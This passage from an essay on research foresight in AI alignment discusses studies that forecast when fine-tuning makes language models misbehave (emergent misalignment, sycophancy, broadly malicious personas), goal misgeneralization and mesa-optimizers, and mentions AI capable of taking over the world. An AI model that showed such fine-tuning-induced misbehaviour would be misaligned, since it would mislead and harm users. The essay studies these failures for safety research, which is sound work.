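Dismissing every old text would also be a mistake. Merton described an opposite process, "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people forget who introduced it. Wei Dai forgot writing the 2003 message about evolution and AI, so a historian who relied on people's memories would have missed a real precursor.

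A fair test of foresight therefore has to deal with claims of both kinds, and three rules would help.

First, the prediction must be dated before the predictor could have heard about the result. Barnett's and Hubinger's posts easily meet this condition, but even a sincere reply to an announcement does not.

Second, it has to be specific enough to fail. One could check this by borrowing the design of Evans's survey. Readers who don't know the result would get the old text and a list containing the real result and several plausible alternatives, then say which one the text predicts. With Barnett's post, most readers would probably choose the surplus keys. Fraser's prediction fits too many of the alternatives for readers to identify the real result.

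Third, failed predictions have to count. Suppose someone publishes 50 guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a single success from such a list is very little evidence of foresight. The keys and the maze became well known, but people proposed other experiments too. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, for instance, suggests testing whether an agent that can observe a reward signal in its environment learns to pursue the signal itself. The two well-known successes were therefore picked from a list of unknown length. To find out how much foresight the people writing about inner alignment in 2019 had, someone would have to compile all their proposals, including those that nobody ran and those whose results differed from the prediction.

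### Can anyone forecast research results?

Evans ended his April 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviours instead of finding them by accident. Several groups have since measured how well people and AI systems forecast the results of AI research, though mostly on easier questions.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave forecasters descriptions of two methods for the same task and asked which had scored better. Five experts in natural language processing, from a pool of 25, voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for looking up earlier papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

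Those percentages correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45. Someone guessing at random would typically land within about 7 percentage points of 50%, so the system's lead on this set could be partly luck. The full test set of 1,585 pairs provides much stronger evidence. The system was right 77% of the time on it, while leading models without the extra training did no better than chance. The system also got 63.6% on ideas from an unpublished set of 35, which it could not have read about. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

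These results show that the research literature contains usable clues about which methods will work, even if experts can't easily use them. But the forecaster is given both ideas and the measure of success and only has to pick the winner, whereas Betley was not given two descriptions of a failure to choose between.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, came closer to Evans's question. Each forecasting problem specifies a model, a dataset for fine-tuning it, and a kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that the fine-tuning will make this misbehaviour significantly more common. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. They reserved the five strongest models and some datasets for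 the final test, to imitate predicting the behaviour of a new, stronger model.

They scored forecasters partly by the chance that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
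| Leading AI models, given a description of the case | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past cases | 0.68 |
| The researchers' combined system | 0.80 |

In the combined system, an AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards a given misbehaviour and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour has increased in other training runs and how often the model already showed it.

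The probabilities were also fairly good. The combined system had a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an increase counts as 1 and no increase as 0, so lower is better. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The system's score was a little over a fifth lower than that.

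The system works largely because researchers had already discovered emergent misalignment. Its formula relies almost entirely on a rating of how broadly a dataset pushes towards misbehaviour, which Chen and colleagues included because earlier studies had found that a broad persona drives the effect. The forecaster also chooses from a fixed list of 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest a harder test, hiding some kinds during training and checking whether the system still flags datasets that cause them. This would test whether it can predict that something will go wrong without identifying what.

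Some of the relevant information may be inside the model before any fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, and found that this activity could help predict how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. Someone would still have to decide to fine-tune the model on bad examples and ask it those questions.

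Researchers have also tried to train a model to predict how it would generalize from fine-tuning. They put examples from one area, such as bad career advice, into the model's prompt and asked it a question from another area, such as finance. Normally this doesn't reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, because a model that has only read bad advice in its prompt will often still answer well. So they fine-tuned copies of the model on the examples, recorded the copies' answers, and trained the original to give the same answers from the prompt alone. They used 50 areas of advice for training and kept 50 others for the test.

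A model with 4 billion parameters learned to do this better than simple baselines, including in areas it hadn't trained on, but a model with half a billion parameters did not. The researchers point out that the task isn't very surprising, because a person who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that bad advice in one area will spread to another. They therefore looked for cases that a person couldn't guess, and tried to reproduce several strange results from larger models. They failed with models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they had nothing suitable to test the method on.

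Larger models might solve that problem, but they may have been trained on reports of the failures they are asked to predict. A test of foresight needs surprising failures, and these attract a lot of attention once they are published. Researchers could keep some new findings unpublished until forecasters had committed to their predictions, as Evans's team did for its survey. They could also ask for probabilities this time.

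## What ripeness would mean for choosing research

Researchers who can't foresee a framing still have to decide where to look for one. If most framings are ripe, whoever publishes one is usually only slightly ahead of somebody else, which may be a reason to work on something different.

### Wentworth's case for singletons

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024) that simultaneous discoveries are the right thing to study for learning which parts of history were predictable. But he thinks people who want their own research to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because a finding that was about to arrive anyway changes little.

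Wentworth couldn't find a list of such discoveries, so he asked readers for examples and gave four himself: Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The closest work before Shannon's that Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

One reply was that a singleton is hard to verify, which is much like Merton's point that rivals stop once a discovery is published. Shannon and Einstein may have worked in fields that were ready for their ideas, and news of their work may have spread before the runners-up could publish. Late in life, Einstein wrote that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", but his biographer Walter Isaacson guessed that someone else would have needed at least ten more years to discover it.

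It is easier to tell how far ahead a neglected discovery was, because rivals had no reason to stop working on the problem. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, hardly anyone noticed, and other scientists found them again in 1900. But Mendel's work probably made little difference, since genetics got its laws from the people who rediscovered them. So the best evidence that someone was decades ahead often comes from work that had little effect.

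The same commenter suggested that better evidence would be, for example, a proof that is lost among a dead mathematician's papers, found 40 years later and immediately recognized as a major advance. Évariste Galois's case comes close. He died in 1832, his main work on equations was published in 1846, and nobody seems to have matched it in between.

Five years before Wentworth, Richard Ngo (2019) asked a similar question about which advances would have taken the longest to appear without their actual discoverer. Scientific progress seemed surprisingly continuous to him, with most breakthroughs building on existing ideas. He also wanted to adjust for the pace of the period, so that making a discovery a decade early in the 20th century might be as impressive as making one half a century early in ancient Greece. By that standard, a discovery made six months early in AI research could be as impressive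 as one made years early in a slower field.

Someone objected that Ngo's definition would include discoveries that were long overdue. Morley's theorem, a fact about triangles, went unnoticed for about 2,000 years after the Greeks could have proved it. It might have stayed unnoticed for much longer without Frank Morley, but it was hardly ahead of its time. The difference between overdue discoveries and those ahead of their time doesn't matter for Wentworth's purposes, because either kind would have been missing for a long time without its discoverer.

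### How much time a discoverer saves

If other people would find a framing at a steady rate of λ a year, removing the first discoverer delays it by 1/λ years on average. The delay is about 6 months for a framing with 2 further discoverers expected a year, and about 10 years for a framing with 0.1. Measured in years of delay, the discoverer of the second framing makes 20 times as much difference.

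This does not settle the matter in Wentworth's favour, because it leaves out the chance of success. A framing may have a low rate of discovery because few people are looking for it, or because each of them is unlikely to find it. In the second case, a newcomer is unlikely to find it either.

The table uses invented numbers to show what one more person can expect to contribute. The last column is that person's chance of finding the framing in a year, multiplied by the delay this would prevent.

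| Other people looking | Each person's yearly chance | Average delay prevented by a discovery | Expected gain from a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 6 months | 4 days |
| 10 | 20% | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 years | 4 days |
| 5 | 2% | 10 years | 10 weeks |

If N other people are looking and everyone has the same yearly chance p of success, the expected gain is p × 1/(Np), or 1/N of a year, so the problem's difficulty cancels out. A hard problem that a hundred people are working on is no better a choice than an easy one with the same number. On this calculation, singletons are attractive because few people were looking for them.

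Real researchers differ in skill, and someone with an unusual background may have a much better chance than the others. The calculation also counts a year gained in the 2040s the same as a year gained now. If framings are only useful for the next three years, finding the low-rate one saves 2.6 useful years on average instead of 10, while finding the ripe one still saves about 6 months, so the low-rate framing's advantage falls from 20 times to about 5.

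### When six months matter

Sandberg (2018) points out that making something happen earlier can be valuable because it then comes before some other event. A framing that describes a danger is most useful before people build or release the dangerous system. If it arrives six months earlier but nothing important happens in that time, the gain may be close to zero.

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning six months before Betley's team published its paper on emergent misalignment. In those months, a company could have made its model broadly malicious by training it on bad data, and would have had no published evidence that it should check for this. An earlier paper would have been useful even if another group was about to write the same one.

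The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI capable of taking over the world or at least doubling the pace of science, was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. Even if an average of two people a year would discover a framing, there is a 22% chance that nobody would find it in nine months. Someone who took such an early arrival seriously wouldn't leave a ripe framing to others just because they would probably find it.

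A six-month delay can also matter because later work has to wait. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a field with one important discovery a year, each depending on the one before. If someone makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later one also arrives a year early. If each is worth $1 billion a year, the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence continues. But the gain lasts only while each discovery is waiting on the previous one. The demonstration of goal misgeneralization waited more than a year for people to carry it out, so publishing *Risks from Learned Optimization* six months earlier might not have made it happen any sooner.

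### What the second discoverer adds

Under the delay calculation, someone who finds a framing second gets no credit, although the second version can be more useful. Shah's group offered a more general definition and repeated the CoinRun experiment, which made it less likely that the first result depended on a quirk of the setup. The group didn't need to work independently to do either, so a researcher who learns of a rival's paper can still make both kinds of contribution.

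The second discoverer may also be the first to reach an audience. Wei Dai's 2003 message about evolution and AI went mostly unnoticed, while the version that developed around MIRI led to a research programme. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* quotes a reply attributed to the mathematician Lawrence Shepp, when told that someone else had made his discovery first: "Yes, but when I discovered it, it stayed discovered." The important date for a framing of AI risk is when people start using it to check their systems, and that date may depend more on the second discoverer than on the first.

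### The claim that researchers don't stack

All this assumes that other people might find the same idea. In his 2023 post "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack", Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the best alignment researchers seldom converge. Researchers stack if four times as many can do the job in about a quarter of the time. He thinks each talented newcomer with a vision instead pursues a new direction. Adding Wentworth to the field, for instance, did little to speed up the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano.

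If the space of promising ideas is that wide, nearly every good idea should occur to only one researcher. A researcher who drops a line of work could then expect nobody else to pick it up.

Wentworth's impressions don't quite fit this. In the 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he told Daniel Filan that people's views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. He said that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had started from very different directions and were by then working on basically the same problem, which was what abstractions are and where human concepts come from. He and Soares could both be right, because people can work on the same problem without producing anything the others can use, but they disagree about whether these researchers were converging.

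Beginners seem to converge even more. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. That idea is extremely ripe by the definition used so far, but Wentworth thought it was bad. Evan Hubinger replied that such suggestions were reasonable but were whole research topics, not solutions. Duplicate proposals show that an idea is easy to think of, and a funder who took duplication as a sign of quality would end up paying for the same proposal many times.

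The simultaneous discoveries documented in AI safety are only weak evidence against Soares, because the people involved had mostly been in contact or read the same text. Shortcut learning and underspecification are better evidence that separate groups converge, but they came from outside the small circle Soares was describing.

More importantly, Soares was writing about attempts to solve the alignment problem, whereas these cases are descriptions of failures. Two teams that fine-tune similar models may see the same strange behaviour because the models do behave that way. Nothing comparable pushes two people towards the same solution when there is no working solution to observe. Framings could therefore often be ripe once the right systems exist, even if solutions seldom are. The concepts behind a framing may be more like solutions in this respect, since nobody could observe a mesa-optimizer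 in 2016.

AI systems may change how much adding researchers helps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes research as limited by either the available effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. It gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example of the second. A large team of agents could test a thousand variations of a known failure in parallel. But if they all run on one model, they may explore a wide space of ideas no better than a few people would.

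### Knowing that an idea will come, but not when

A research group could use ripeness by waiting, with its people on other work, until an enabling condition arrives, and then quickly looking for the ideas it makes possible.

The invented rates show why this is appealing. Suppose a group would find a framing at a rate of 0.1 a year before some tool exists and 2 a year afterwards. Five years of work before the tool gives a 39% chance of finding it, and six months of work afterwards gives 63%. Ord made the point more generally in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He called the problem nearsightedness, because people working long before a danger arrives can't see it clearly, so they may work on the wrong danger, use poor tools, or do what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now would be worth less than a tenth as much as the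 same research done later.

But this policy depends on noticing when the time has come, and Gwern argues that people are very bad at that. His main evidence is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers predicted the technology of the following decades with remarkable accuracy. Few of them profited, because they were usually a few years too early or too late. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and displays were good enough for it.

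Even afterwards, it can be hard to say when an idea became ripe. Jaron Lanier, who worked on the earlier headsets, blames their failure on the cost of components. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built his device for about $500 in mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. If Luckey is right, anyone waiting for a clear signal would have kept waiting for years after the idea became ripe. Asking experts might not have helped, since researchers whose jobs depend on a subject have little reason to say that it should wait 20 years.

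Gwern was writing mostly about start-ups, where being early can mean bankruptcy. A safety researcher who runs an experiment too early loses much less. If the experiment fails because the models are too weak, the write-up can still be used when stronger models arrive. Gwern recommends treating early attempts as prototypes that show what is missing, and revisiting old failures when conditions change. A safety team could do this with little effort by keeping a list of proposed and failed experiments and running the most promising ones on each new generation of models.

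### Paying for exploration beforehand

The alternative to waiting is to fund open-ended exploration before anyone knows what it will find. Ord acknowledged that some work has to start early because it takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Developing concepts can be like this. For example, the goal misgeneralization experiments built on ideas from *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

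Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to start early. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. In his simpler model, the relative value of the two is a product of three ratios:

(chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of today's work to the early case ÷ its relevance to the late case) × (total work the late case will get ÷ total work the early case will get)

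The last ratio is included because extra work adds less when many other people contribute. The median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late case, even though they thought early arrival much less likely. Their guesses varied a lot, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio. In a second model, in which work today attracts more work later, work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Applied to framings, the first model gives a reason to look now for failures that could appear in the next few systems, because few people will get the chance, and to leave failures of distant systems to the larger field that will exist by then.

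Ord's more recent advice is similar. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* quotes him as recommending that people hedge against AI arriving soon while using the opportunities that a late arrival would give them. His 80% range for its arrival ran from 3 to 100 years.

Exploration only helps if people explore different things. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Conjecture complained that the available mentorship centred on a few existing directions, and announced an incubator called Refine to produce new ones. Wentworth had newcomers look for holes in their own plans so that they would get past the common ideas sooner. Commenters on his post warned that a standard objection may itself be wrong, and that a newcomer who has learned to accept it won't find the mistake.

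Gwern suggests dividing the money by Thompson sampling, in which a funder picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. A direction with a 5% chance of being the best would get about one grant in 20. Directions that keep failing get less, but never quite nothing, which matters because a new tool can make a direction workable after it has failed.

### Which policy fits which view

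If Merton was right that discoveries become nearly inevitable once their conditions exist, little is lost by waiting, and a single researcher's choice of framing hardly matters. Researchers would do better to work on creating those conditions. Building a tool like Procgen a year earlier may bring forward every finding held up by its absence, including those that nobody has thought of.

If chance matters as much as Price and Simonton believed, researchers will miss many possible framings however good their tools are. That is a reason to pay many people to explore, with as little contact between them as they can tolerate, and to accept some duplicated work.

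Wentworth's view supports choosing neglected questions. It is most convincing for concepts and solutions, where few people are looking and researchers can't count on observing the answer in a model's behaviour.

Findings like emergent misalignment, which was probably ripe but unforeseen, call for broad testing. A group that had waited for a specific prediction would have missed it, and years of theory might not have produced one. With very little effort, any company that fine-tunes models could do what Betley did and ask each new model some questions unrelated to its fine-tuning.

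*Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that some groups are building to predict upcoming discoveries and who will make them. If these systems work, they would help researchers decide which framings to leave for others to find. But if every laboratory follows the same predictions, more people will look for each predicted framing, and each person's work will bring its discovery forward by less time.
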